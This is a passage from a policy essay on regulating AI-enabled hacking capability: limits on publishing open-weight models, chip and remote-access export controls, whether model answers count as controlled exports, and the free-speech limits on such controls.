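NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has listed ways to limit the publication of model weights, including a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for companies that receive the weights, and staged release to gradually larger groups. The US government has not imposed such limits. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models, and the Commerce Department later announced that it would not enforce the rule.

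An American limit on publication would not affect the strongest open-weight models, because they are Chinese. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. Another article there objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful, and that export controls do little about misuse at home.

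The Chinese government is better placed to stop Chinese developers from publishing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. The October draft of the restrictions exempted already public technology and offered simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final version is similar, it probably won't stop people abroad from downloading the next Kimi or GLM model.

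Governments could also let developers publish open models but require them to reduce the risks first. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to meet risk-reduction requirements too. Moonshot did something like this voluntarily when it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it.

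Computing power is easier to control than knowledge, because advanced chips are physical objects that sit in large data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a new rule meant to limit China's remote use of advanced computing. The accusations against Moonshot, which included using restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand, show why such rules might be necessary.

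Chip controls could slow the companies that train frontier-scale open-weight models. They can't do much to stop people from adapting a published model, because that can take little computing. The computing for TU Wien's final training runs cost $121.

### When a model's answer is an export

Export rules might also apply to what a model writes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that they already do, because the rules define controlled information by its content and make no exception for machine-written information. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category, although the testers did not build anything to check the answers.

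The article argues that the developer of a closed model would usually be the exporter, since it decides who gets access. Civil liability for a wrongful export is strict, so a developer could be liable even if the user had tricked the model. Exemptions for published information would not always protect the developer, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication.

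For hacking, the Commerce Department's distinctions would have strange results. An exploit that a model writes for a user in China would normally fall outside the intrusion-software rule, but an unpublished explanation of how to develop it could need a licence. The explanation would be exempt if the user was responsible for fixing the flaw, but the model has no reliable way to check that or the user's nationality. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality either.

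An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is subject to controls, while a model answers a question in seconds. Just Security therefore recommends strict rules for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, and asks officials to consider whether foreign models can supply the same information. Considering that would rule out many controls on ordinary hacking advice, because open-weight models already give it. The case would be stronger for controlling answers that only a leading closed model can produce.

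### How the alternatives compare with restricting a model

A closed frontier model is easy to find and easy to withdraw, because one company runs it. Most of the alternatives do worse on at least one of those points:

| What to control | Can officials find it? | Can they keep it from attackers? | Who would lose more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools and write-ups | Yes | No | Defenders |
| Unpublished exploits | Sometimes | Partly, until theft or rediscovery | Attackers, if bug reports stay exempt |
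| Former intelligence staff | Mostly | Partly | Attackers |
| Commercial training environments | Mostly | Until developers build their own | Unclear |
| A closed model's answers | The developer can | Partly | Depends on how well filters work |
| Advanced chips | Mostly | Partly | Developers in restricted countries |
| A closed frontier model | Yes | Until an equivalent appears, recently four to seven months | Disputed |
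| Published model weights | Yes | No | Defenders |

Controls on unpublished exploits and on the people who make them do the least harm to defenders relative to attackers, since an ordinary defender rarely needs another country's secret exploits. But they cover only a little of the skill that now reaches attackers through models. If controls on chips and on closed models' answers slow the developers of open-weight models, a restriction on a frontier model will delay attackers for longer. Those controls would therefore work better alongside model restrictions than in place of them.

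### Free speech and research

In the United States, controls on knowledge also raise constitutional problems. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption and persuaded federal judges that source code was speech.

Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights. They still conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that restricting open release or access to a model's service would be a prior restraint by administrative means. Their conclusion carries some weight because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal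 obstacles. They add that Congress would have to authorize any such limits, and suggest the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons, as a precedent.

One reply is that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay, because people run them and hardly anyone reads them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. Courts have traditionally required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge for licences that affect speech. A licensing system with these protections would also address some of the complaints about the June order, which gave Anthropic no hearing before it took effect.

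The researchers' objection is harder to answer, because they need to share findings with people they don't know, including students and foreign colleagues who aren't responsible for fixing the flaw. The American rule exempts published research, so a scientist can avoid the control by publishing. This protects open research, but attackers can read the same papers. Removing the exemption would bring back the problem that almost 300 commenters complained about in 2015, and researchers in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could still publish.
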